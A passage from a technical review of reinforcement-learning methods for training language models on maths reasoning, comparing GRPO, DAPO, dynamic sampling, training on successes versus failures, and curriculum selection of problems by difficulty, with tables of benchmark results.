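| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 68.4% | 72.5% | 4.1 |

The two models with the highest collapse rates improved the most. A model can therefore learn quickly with a high collapse rate, and comparing rates across models is a poor way to tell which have stagnated. The table doesn't show that collapse helps, because both models started below 32% and had plenty of room to improve.

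A low collapse rate doesn't guarantee good training, and He and colleagues describe it as "necessary but not sufficient". They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied, from 0.1 to 1.0. The collapse rate fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy was highest between 0.3 and 0.5. The rate also exceeded 0.45 on both the easiest and the hardest problems, because it counts groups whose answers all succeed together with groups whose answers all fail.

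The rate may be more useful for following a single run. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, reports that the zero-variance share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs. In runs that later collapsed, it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. These thresholds probably don't carry over to other set-ups. The share averaged 0.51 in Yoo and colleagues' 4B run, but the model's average score on five maths benchmarks still rose from 17.4% to 27.8%.

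### Whether easy or hard problems do the damage

A pooled rate could predict poor results mainly because it includes problems the policy can't solve. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at all-wrong groups alone in *Train Less, Learn More*. At a series of checkpoints for two GRPO variants, they recorded the share of problems with no correct answer and each variant's test score relative to the better of the two. The correlation between these measures was −0.86, which suggests that pooled figures like those of He and colleagues may depend heavily on hard problems.

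The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The better variant gets a relative score of exactly 1 at every checkpoint, and successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so the correlation may mostly reflect the single fact that the variant with fewer all-wrong problems scored higher. The correlation also doesn't show that the all-wrong problems caused the difference, because a weaker policy fails more problems whatever made it weaker.

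The same experiments give little evidence that all-correct groups lower accuracy. AERO, a method developed by Zhang, Han and colleagues, gives the model extra attempts at problems it has failed. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a larger share of problems were all-correct with AERO than with GRPO, but test accuracy was about the same, at 34.5% with AERO and 34.0% with GRPO. Some of the extra all-correct problems may be due to group size, because AERO starts with eight attempts per problem while GRPO used 16, and smaller groups are more often all-correct.

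A high all-correct share may mean that the policy has learned the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises logging the zero-variance share from the first step and warns that learning has stopped once all answers within each group receive the same reward. This can happen either because the run is stuck or because it has finished. To tell these cases apart, a trainer needs separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups, along with accuracy on problems outside the training set. If nearly every training group is all-correct but accuracy on other problems is still low, the policy has run out of useful training problems, or the checker is too lenient.

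Logs also can't show how much a policy would learn if more of its groups contained both successes and failures. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) reports that under GRPO, usually less than half of each batch was informative. ARPO, a method that reuses earlier answers, substantially increased that share on a small geometry dataset but improved performance only a little. The paper suggests inaccurate advantage estimates as a possible reason for the small gain.

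## Experiments that separate rewarding successes from correcting failures

An ordinary training run makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely at the same time, so its results can't show which of the two matters more. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained on each kind of answer alone in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. One copy of the model learned only from its correct answers, each weighted +1, and another only from its wrong answers, each weighted −1.

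They had to turn off the normalisation their training code usually applies, because it would have cancelled these equal rewards, as it does in GRPO's all-correct groups.

| Trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
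| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The failures-only policy got no reward for correct answers, but its single-attempt score on MATH was within a point of GRPO's. The successes-only policy did nearly as well on MATH and best of all on AIME, a harder competition, but it fell behind when each policy had many attempts. Its pass@256 on MATH was almost six points below the original model's, so it could no longer solve some problems that the original model could. The MATH figures are better evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, and the ten-point gap between the failures-only and successes-only policies amounts to three of them.

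The failures-only policy also had fewer answers to learn from, because a policy that gets three quarters of its answers right produces three successes for every failure.

The gap was wider with Qwen3-4B, which already had a "thinking" mode for long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Training on failures alone brought its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% it reached with thinking on. Training on successes alone didn't improve the model and made it clearly worse on MATH. In this case, training on failures helped the model recover a skill it already had, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that such training teaches new skills.

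Training on failures alone doesn't work for long runs. Accuracy fell noticeably after hundreds of updates, but it didn't when successes were also used at a tenth of their normal weight.

### One update, token by token

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B lead to correct answers and C leads to a wrong one. The table shows how training on a single sampled answer changes the logits that produce these probabilities.

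| Token | Probability | Success that used A | Success that used B | Failure that used C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

A success that used A lowers B three times as much as C, although B is also right. The update contains no information about B, so it takes from the other tokens in proportion to their probability. A failure that used C raises both A and B. (The formula that Zhu and colleagues derive multiplies each column by the probability of the sampled token, which changes the sizes but not the pattern.)

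The researchers conclude that rewarding successes narrows the distribution, while penalising failures spreads probability over the alternatives. Whether penalising failures has this effect depends on how likely the wrong token was. If it was the most likely token, lowering its probability makes several alternatives more likely. But when the wrong token was already rare, as on an easy problem, the penalty mostly removes an option and makes the distribution slightly narrower.

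Average updates don't explain why the two policies turned out so differently. If we weight each column by its token's probability, the two success columns add up to +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for C, and the failure column gives the same numbers. This follows from Davis and Recht's rule, because the weights of a right and a wrong answer differ by 1 in both cases.

The two methods differ in noise, though. In this example, successes-only training updates on 90% of samples, and most of those updates raise the probability of A or B and lower the other's. These changes cancel on average but not in any one batch, so chance imbalances can build up. Once one token dominates, most updates are tiny and the policy tends to stay there. Failures-only training updates on the other 10% of samples and stops when the failures stop. Noise may not be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues took several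 steps per batch and limited how far each could move the policy, and that limit works differently for positive and negative weights.

Their measurements fit this account. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, dropped quickly under successes-only training and more gradually under GRPO, but stayed close to its original level under failures-only training. The successes-only policy also had the highest share of problems with all eight answers correct, so it saturated its training problems faster. Unlike GRPO, it kept updating on those problems.

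### Repeated reinforcement of solved problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* follows the same set-up through 20 passes over the training data. The share of training that went to problems the model answered correctly seven or eight times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on the separate MATH-500 test stayed at about 72%. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compares two training strategies and reports a similar mismatch, in which one strategy had a clear lead in training reward but only a marginal lead on the test set.

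The paper on diversity collapse also includes a more direct test, which restricts updates to problems with a given number of successes. Training only on problems where all eight answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. So the loss of diversity comes largely from problems the policy can already solve, at least in this model.

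### Reducing the weight of correct answers

GRPO both rewards successes and penalizes failures, and in each group the positive advantages balance the negative ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this balance in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH problems, they multiplied the advantages of correct answers by ten in one run and divided them by ten in another.

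Giving successes extra weight did not improve results. Entropy fell fastest in this run, and with more than 16 attempts the policy did worse than the others on MATH and AIME 2025. Giving successes less weight beat GRPO on all three benchmarks, and the lead grew with the number of attempts.

The explanation uses S, the sum of the advantages in a group. If we treat every complete answer as having its own logit, a sampled answer's logit changes in proportion to its advantage minus S times its probability. An unsampled answer's logit changes in proportion to −S times its probability. Under GRPO, S is zero, so the logits of unsampled answers don't change. If four of eight answers are right and the advantages of successes are multiplied by 0.1, S is 4 × 0.1 − 4 = −3.6. The logit of every unsampled answer, including correct ones that the policy has yet to produce, then rises in proportion to 3.6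 times the answer's probability.

The same change made training unstable. Entropy kept rising, and late in the run the number of problems with only wrong answers jumped. Yu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer with a high probability can gain more from the second part of the formula than it loses through its advantage. In the example, this would require a probability above 0.28. I expect the policy would give such an answer about twice in eight attempts, and two penalties would outweigh the gain.

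Complete solutions of several hundred tokens also rarely have probabilities that high. The evidence for the instability itself is stronger, because Zhu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained on failures alone.

Yu and colleagues' method, A-GRAE, multiplies the advantage of each correct answer by the average reward in the current batch. When 40% of answers are right, successes get 0.4 of their usual weight, and they regain nearly all of it as accuracy approaches 100%. The method therefore cuts the weight of successes most when they are rare, though one might expect the opposite if successes teach least on easy tasks. It also shifts weight from easy to hard problems during training. Together, the two changes raised GRPO's single-attempt score on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and its pass@256 from 95.0% to 96.5%. The lower weight on successes mainly improved scores with many attempts,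 and it has no effect when every answer in a group is correct.

The objective in *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) raises the score of each correct answer relative to the wrong answers to the same problem. If there are no wrong answers, it compares the correct answer only with itself, and the result is the same whatever the policy does. Training worked better when Zhang and Stratos kept only problems with at least half the answers wrong than when they dropped only problems whose answers all earned the same reward.

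*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This difference is relevant to methods that deliberately produce failures, such as the one Yang and colleagues use for saturated problems.

### Live feedback that grew more positive

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) deployed an agent that followed typed instructions from human players in a card-collecting game. While the agent moved, the player could press a button to approve or disapprove. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent on all the feedback so far.

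Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Players approved of 44.9% of its actions in the first round and 60.3% in the last, while disapproval fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. The ratio of praise to criticism rose from about 4:1 to about 13:1. The first agent reached 70.4% when Suhr and Artzi deployed it again at the end, so some of the improvement came from the players. Suhr and Artzi suspect that progress slowed after the sixth round because of the model's limits, though scarcer criticism could have contributed.

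In a separate five-round experiment, one agent learned only from positive feedback, with all negative feedback discarded. At first it did about as well as the agent that learned from both kinds, but by the fourth round its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the other agent. Positive feedback alone still improved accuracy from the initial 70.6%, but including negative feedback improved it further, even though little of the feedback was negative.

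The comparison may exaggerate the value of criticism. When an action had no feedback of its own, the system gave it the feedback for a later action, up to eight steps ahead. Without the criticism, an action that a player had disapproved of could be given the praise for a later one, so the praise-only agent may have learned to repeat some of its mistakes.

### The case for training on successes alone

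Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found much less need to train on failures. Their method, RAFT++, samples four answers per problem, keeps only the correct ones and makes them more probable. It also corrects for changes in the model since the answers were sampled, and limits the size of each update. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ averaged 56.1% on three maths benchmarks, against 56.3% for GRPO. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it averaged 27.6%, against 28.4% for GRPO.

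Learning from failures could even be worse than ignoring them. A method that gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline, reached only 53.9% and 24.2%. When Xiong and colleagues removed all-wrong groups from this method, the Llama model's training reward improved considerably. Removing all-correct groups didn't help much. Every answer in those groups had a weight of +1, so this is fairly direct evidence that reinforcing solved problems did little harm, at least to training reward. The benefit of removing all-wrong groups is harder to reconcile with the gains in pass@256 from training only on wrong answers. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, and a policy can find more solutions in 256 attempts without becoming more accurate in one.

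The same difference in measures accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues. Their successes-only policy was also competitive when judged on a single attempt, the measure Xiong and colleagues used. Repetition may matter as well. Xiong and colleagues drew 1,024 problems per iteration from about 860,000, so one full pass would take some 840 iterations. Zhu and colleagues' policies went through their 7,500 problems in about seven steps.

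RAFT++ still lost diversity. It learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. On the Llama model, loosening the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability kept entropy steadier and improved later results. Training only on successes is simple and learns quickly at first, but over a longer run the loss of diversity can limit single-attempt accuracy too.

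### Learning from one solved problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on copies of a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to as much as 74%, about the same as with 1,209 problems. The model kept improving on test problems after it had solved the training problem, which seems to contradict the idea that solved problems teach little.

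One of their problems asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all the steps of the solution, but the problem wasn't saturated at the start, when the model gave the dataset's answer of 12.8 in only 6.3% of its attempts. A more accurate answer is 12.7. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 training steps, and the average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

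Rare failures could account for some of this improvement. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers. Even at a pass rate of 99.9%, about one answer would fail per step, for a total of nearly 1,500 failures between steps 100 and 1,540. GRPO gives rare failures a large weight, so the model can still be corrected regularly while its training curve looks flat at 100%. Testing this explanation would require removing the few groups with both correct and incorrect answers after saturation and seeing whether the improvement stopped.

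The evidence is more direct for the entropy term, a part of the objective that rewards varied output. This term still has an effect when all the answers in a group are correct. Without it, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement after step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8. More varied answers also include more failures, so both explanations may apply.

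Much of the total gain had little to do with the problem itself. Training with only the entropy term and no reward raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. Training on each of two problems that the model almost never got right still raised the score, by 18 points for one and 9 for the other. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some problems, and from the full training set, to better formatting. The original model sometimes repeated itself without giving a final answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 1.5 points on average from the sail problem. The reported scores also come from the checkpoints that did best on the test benchmarks, which inflates the results of long runs.

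Reward still mattered. The model reached 71.8% with the policy-gradient term alone, but only 57.0% when the researchers replaced the recorded answer with 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, made almost no difference. This distinguishes the result from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises much later, usually with the help of such a penalty.

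Later studies support the one-example effect more clearly than the claim about learning after saturation. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that training on a single, carefully chosen maths problem can improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains on logic puzzles of the same type as the training example but little transfer to other types.

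*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) suggests another possible cause, sharpening, in which training makes the model commit more strongly to answers it already favours. This helps wherever those answers happen to be correct. In the experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on six problems, one at a time, with a reward based on the model's own confidence instead of a correct answer. The answers with the highest rewards were mostly wrong, but the model's answers to two unseen problems still went from wrong to right. Two test problems are very few, but they show that accuracy on new problems can rise even when the model has learned nothing correct about the problem it trained on.

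## Experiments that drop or replace solved problems

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so an obvious remedy is to use those samples on problems that get a mix of correct and incorrect answers. A trainer can discard groups with identical scores after sampling them or try to avoid sampling them.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* uses a procedure it calls dynamic sampling. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, samples a group of answers to each one and checks them. It discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and puts the others in a buffer. It keeps drawing prompts until the buffer holds enough groups for a full batch, then computes advantages and updates the policy. A discarded prompt stays in the dataset and can come up again.

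DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50% by adding dynamic sampling, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. But it added dynamic sampling last, on top of four other changes, so the result doesn't measure its effect on plain GRPO. The eight-point gain is also fewer than three of AIME's 30 problems.

If a trainer discards uniform groups, and they make up a share z of the total, it has to generate 1/(1 − z) groups for each one it keeps. That is two groups when half are uniform, and five at the 80% that Liu and colleagues found in tool calling. In maths runs on three models, Okonkwo and colleagues found that dynamic sampling used 2.4 to 2.9 times as many rollouts as GRPO for the same number of updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 44.1% to 45.7%, and training time from 19.8 to 41.6 hours. Liu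 and colleagues also report a significant slowdown, although *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a system that waits for a whole batch spends most of its time on the few longest answers.

Okonkwo and colleagues showed that discarding uniform groups doesn't change the average direction of the update. A refilled batch is much like a larger GRPO batch, which produces a less noisy update in the same direction. This counts against the claim in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) that dynamic sampling biases training towards a narrow band of medium problems.

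*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) allows a rough check of this. With eight prompts per step and eight answers to each, plain GRPO brought Qwen3-1.7B to 40.2% on held-out maths problems. Dynamic sampling reached 42.5% but generated an average of 137 answers per step instead of 64. With 16 prompts per step, and therefore 128 answers, plain GRPO reached 41.4%, so a larger batch accounts for about half of the gain. The remaining 1.1 points could be chance, since each figure averages only two runs and single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

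*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling raised the training objective but did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the method may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. This doesn't match the procedure in *DAPO*, which drops all of a prompt's answers together. A simpler explanation is that groups whose answers all get the same reward add zeros to the average objective, so leaving them out can raise the average even if the policy is no better.

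### Removing solved problems permanently

Dynamic sampling uses compute on a solved problem every time it comes up. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) instead track each prompt's pass rate and permanently drop a prompt once its rate reaches 0.9. They reason that once a prompt becomes easy, it usually stays easy. The rule is part of ScaleRL, a training recipe developed largely at Meta.

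Under a permanent rule, a problem removed by chance also never returns. ScaleRL samples 16 answers per prompt, so a problem needs 15 correct answers to reach the threshold. If the rule used only the latest 16 answers, a problem with a true pass rate of 0.8 would have a 14% chance of removal on each pass through the data, and a better than even chance over five passes.

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect by fitting an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out maths problems as computing time increased. One parameter of the curve is the ceiling it approaches, and another is how efficiently training approaches that ceiling. The ceiling rose when they added the removal rule to a baseline recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model. It also rose in a separate test in which they left uniform groups out of the loss average without refilling the batch.

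The gain in final performance mostly disappeared in a larger test. The researchers started from the complete recipe, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Ceilings from repeated runs of the same recipe vary by about 0.02 in pass rate. To compare efficiency, the researchers refitted the curves with the same ceiling for every version, so the efficiency figures may include some small differences in final performance. The evidence that permanent removal saves computing time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final model.

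ByteDance's *DAPO* keeps solved prompts in the dataset, while Meta's recipe removes them permanently. In work done at Amazon, Liu and colleagues skip a prompt if all its answers were correct in the previous one or two passes, an exclusion they describe as temporary. They also update the policy on only some of the sampled answers. Together, these changes let training reach comparable performance 1.7 times as fast for single tool requests and 2.6 times as fast for longer conversations.

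### Predicting which problems will be informative

Other methods, several of which Koyluoglu describes, try to predict which problems will produce mixed groups before generating any answers. The probability that GRESO skips a prompt grows with the number of consecutive uniform groups the prompt has recently produced. MoPPS keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate, draws a value from each distribution and chooses prompts whose values are close to a target near one half, where rewards vary most.

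Methods that track individual prompts need each prompt to appear repeatedly. Koyluoglu trained on 37,970 problems for 250 steps, and the average problem came up only 0.03 to 0.21 times per run. The Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC) therefore pools information across problems of similar difficulty.

Before training, the model answers every problem eight times. TSC sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers, from zero to eight. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of the reward spread, which is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and a variance for the uncertainty of that estimate. Under GRPO, the spread is proportional to the total size of a group's advantages, so a bin with a high spread should produce large updates. Every bin starts with an estimate of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01.

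To choose a problem, TSC draws one random number for each bin from a normal distribution with that bin's estimate as the mean and that bin's variance. It takes the bin with the highest number and picks a problem from it at random. This is Thompson sampling, which mostly chooses the options that look best but sometimes tries an uncertain one. TSC repeats this process until it has enough problems for the training step. The policy then answers them, and GRPO updates the policy as usual, using every group.

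Afterwards TSC corrects the estimate for each bin it used:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (observed spread − old estimate)

The factor g is the bin's variance divided by the sum of that variance and 0.0356, the measured noise of a single group. At the start, g is about 0.22. If all eight answers are correct, the observed spread is 0 and the estimate falls from 0.3 to about 0.23. If four are correct, the spread is 0.5 and the estimate rises to about 0.34. Each observation also reduces the bin's variance. The variance of an unused bin grows slightly at every step, up to its starting value, so TSC eventually tries the bin again in case the policy has changed.

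TSC reduced the number of uniform groups by 55% to 96%, depending on the set-up. Its best held-out accuracy was 42.9%. Uniform sampling, which picks problems at random, reached 41.6%, and accuracy before training was 37.5%. With eight prompts and eight answers per step, TSC reached 42.3% and dynamic sampling reached 42.5%, but dynamic sampling generated about twice as many answers during training.

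This comparison leaves out the 303,760 answers used to sort the problems. A TSC run with eight prompts and eight answers per step used 16,000 answers, and dynamic sampling used 34,280. A developer would need about 17 such runs on the same problems before TSC used fewer answers in total. Koyluoglu suggests that sorting could require fewer answers with fewer attempts per problem, or with a predictor that reads the problem text.

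### How batch shape and learning rate change the ranking

Koyluoglu also shows that a selection method can look better or worse depending on the training set-up. The study used 168 runs to compare TSC with uniform sampling in ten batch configurations, tuning the learning rate separately for each method in each configuration. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Prompts × answers per step | Uniform sampling | TSC | Difference in points | Reduction in uniform groups |
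|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 | 55% |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 | 88% |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 | 96% |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 | 77% |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 | 57% |

Uniform sampling did best with few prompts and many answers to each, because larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures. TSC already picks problems that tend to produce mixed groups, so it benefited more from having more prompts. Uniform sampling was slightly better with 4 prompts and 16 answers to each, while TSC was clearly better with 32 prompts and 4 answers to each, so testing only one of these settings would give a misleading comparison.

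The learning rate matters in a similar way. At 8 × 8, the best rate for TSC was eight times the best rate for uniform sampling. TSC led by an average of 0.26 points in configurations where both methods used a rate of 0.00001, and by 1.31 points where both used 0.00002. The lead was 0.64 points across all ten configurations when each method used its best rate. Many published gains from selecting prompts are only a point or two, so an untuned baseline could account for much of them.

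Across the ten configurations, the correlation between the reduction in uniform groups and the gain in accuracy was about zero, although with so few points the true value could be anywhere from −0.63 to +0.63. This counts somewhat against the idea that wasted groups are what holds training back. The gain correlated more strongly, at 0.88, with how much problem difficulty varied within each step. But when Koyluoglu increased that variation, accuracy improved much less than expected from the correlation, so the variation may not be the cause either.

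The results also depend on the number of parameters trained. All of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Doubling the LoRA rank, which adds more trainable parameters, reduced TSC's lead at 8 × 8 from 2.01 points to 0.48.

### Training on easy or hard problems

ReNCE has a stricter cutoff, at half correct, so it drops a group with seven correct answers out of eight that dynamic sampling would keep. Zhang and Stratos also tried this cutoff with DAPO. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on six maths benchmarks.

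| Method | Drop only uniform groups | Also drop groups with more than half correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

The strict cutoff improved ReNCE by about four points but made almost no difference to DAPO. When only uniform groups were removed, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with few wrong answers give ReNCE weak and noisy comparisons, while DAPO's normalised advantages make it less sensitive to them. Nearly solved problems can therefore harm some training methods but not others. The size of ReNCE's gain is uncertain because about two thirds of it comes from the two small AIME tests.

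In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared training sets of equal size. For the school maths problems of GSM8K, they estimated each problem's difficulty from five attempts by the model before training, then selected the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty and a random tenth, about 747 problems each. They trained for the same number of steps on each set. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points, and its last column gives the share of training steps in which the answers received different rewards.

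| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random | Steps with mixed rewards, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 4% / 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 8% / 30% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 7% / 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 21% / 55% |

For the first three models, training on the easy set clearly worked worst, and it rarely produced mixed rewards. Llama started out weaker, so it still failed some problems in its easy set, and training on that set improved it almost as much as training on the hard set. This fits the theory that the policy's pass rate matters more than any fixed label of difficulty. It also suggests that training may not need mixed rewards in most groups, since Llama gained 36.5 points when only about a fifth of its steps had them.

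The title overstates the case for hard problems, because random selection came within one to five points of the hard set on GSM8K and needs no estimate of difficulty. On a second task, tracking objects as they change places, Phi-4 gained 29.6 points from the easy set and 32.8 from the hard set, and each set contained only about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hard set improved Qwen3-4B on the first AIME 2025 exam, from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question out of 15.

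Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on GSM8K, so it must have started at about 61% or lower. That is suspiciously low, as was the starting score in Nie and colleagues' run on the same benchmark. Some of the initial failures may again have been formatting errors. If so, the "hard" set would contain more of them, and training on it would fix them quickly without necessarily teaching much mathematics.

"Easy" also means different things in different experiments. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), easy problems have pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6 and hard ones at most 1 in 16, so neither set is saturated. On the easy set, sampling more answers per problem mainly made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on that set also tended to reduce the variety of the policy's answers too quickly, and penalties against this helped. On the hard set, the same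 penalties made training unstable. Easy problems of this kind can still be useful, but they may need different training settings from hard ones.

### Forgetting and outdated estimates

A skill could decay once a trainer removes the problems that exercise it. Under GRPO, groups in which every answer is correct don't reinforce the skill, but if the policy starts to forget, its first failures on the problem create a mixed group, which provides a correction. Permanently removing the problem prevents this correction.

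Models seem to rarely forget solved problems from one pass to the next when they train on one kind of task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, solved prompts usually stayed solved in the next pass, even though their all-correct groups had provided no reward signal. Forgetting is more likely over longer periods or when the training material changes, as with the policies that lost ground after training only on hard problems or on instruction following.

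Koyluoglu's results suggest that training on medium problems can maintain or even improve performance on easier ones. TSC drew most of its problems from those the untrained model had solved three to five times out of eight. Yet it scored 0.3 points higher than uniform sampling on the easiest third of the held-out problems. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but it shows no sign of forgetting. Each TSC run also made an average of 21 problems newly reliable (solved in all 16 attempts), compared with 16 problems under uniform sampling. The untrained model had already solved most of these problems 12 to 15 times out of 16. TSC kept its lead in two configurations that Koyluoglu extended to 1,000 steps.

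Estimates of difficulty also go out of date as the policy improves. Okonkwo and colleagues found that methods using each prompt's history drifted towards problems that had become too easy. Two methods that aimed for pass rates near 0.5 were choosing problems with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8. Their own method added an estimate of the policy's general progress, which kept the typical pass rate near 0.5.

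TSC has a milder version of this problem because it never re-sorts its maths questions. Over 1,000 steps, the share of uniform groups rose from 10.7% to 14.2%. Koyluoglu also applied a filter once, before training, to remove questions with zero or eight correct answers. This achieved about half of TSC's gain over uniform sampling. Outdated estimates therefore reduce the benefit of selection but don't eliminate it, at least in short runs.

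### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

Choosing the hardest problems fails when the policy never solves them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a case in which adding easier problems allowed the model to learn. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path while training on these graphs alone.

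Dr. GRPO failed on the hard graphs, as did three other training methods that gave credit for intermediate steps or encouraged at least one success among several attempts. Since no attempt succeeded, the scores for intermediate steps were usually also zero. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried judging the steps with stronger models that could solve the hard graphs. This provided a signal, but the policy still failed and often produced repetitive text.

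The policy did learn to solve the hard graphs when it was trained with Dr. GRPO on an equal mix of those and graphs with five branches of five nodes. Mixing in graphs that were easier still didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the policy often explored just two before answering, but the hard graphs have ten. When the easy graphs' branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the policy solved the easy half of the mix and failed the hard half.

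Training on a mix of all four kinds of graph also worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which problems will help. The model would have learned nothing if the trainer had removed the easier graphs at the start or selected only the problems with the lowest pass rates. The hard sets used by Pikus and colleagues were useful because the models could sometimes solve their problems.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one artificial task, so it's unclear how often easy problems help models learn hard ones in other settings. Of the 500 held-out problems in Koyluoglu's maths runs, the trained policies solved about 36 that the untrained model had never solved in 16 attempts. But two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of this apparent progress was probably due to chance.

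The graph experiment also doesn't show that a trainer has to keep easy problems after the policy has mastered them. The policy could learn from the helpful graphs at the start, and it mastered them only during training. A separate model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. At that pass rate, the hard graphs would produce plenty of mixed groups, and the trainer could probably drop the easier ones.

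## Experiments that train only on solved problems

Dropping solved problems saves computing time, but the policy misses whatever it could still learn from them. To test how much that is, two studies from 2026 trained only on solved problems.

### Starting from a mistake

Kim and colleagues used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that had already learned to reason at length. From the MATH problems it nearly always solved, they kept the 2,147 that it answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, so each problem had at least one known wrong answer.

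Ordinary training on these problems, using Dr. GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. At these pass rates, between 12% and 59% of groups of 16 rollouts should contain at least one failure, but failures this rare give only a weak signal.

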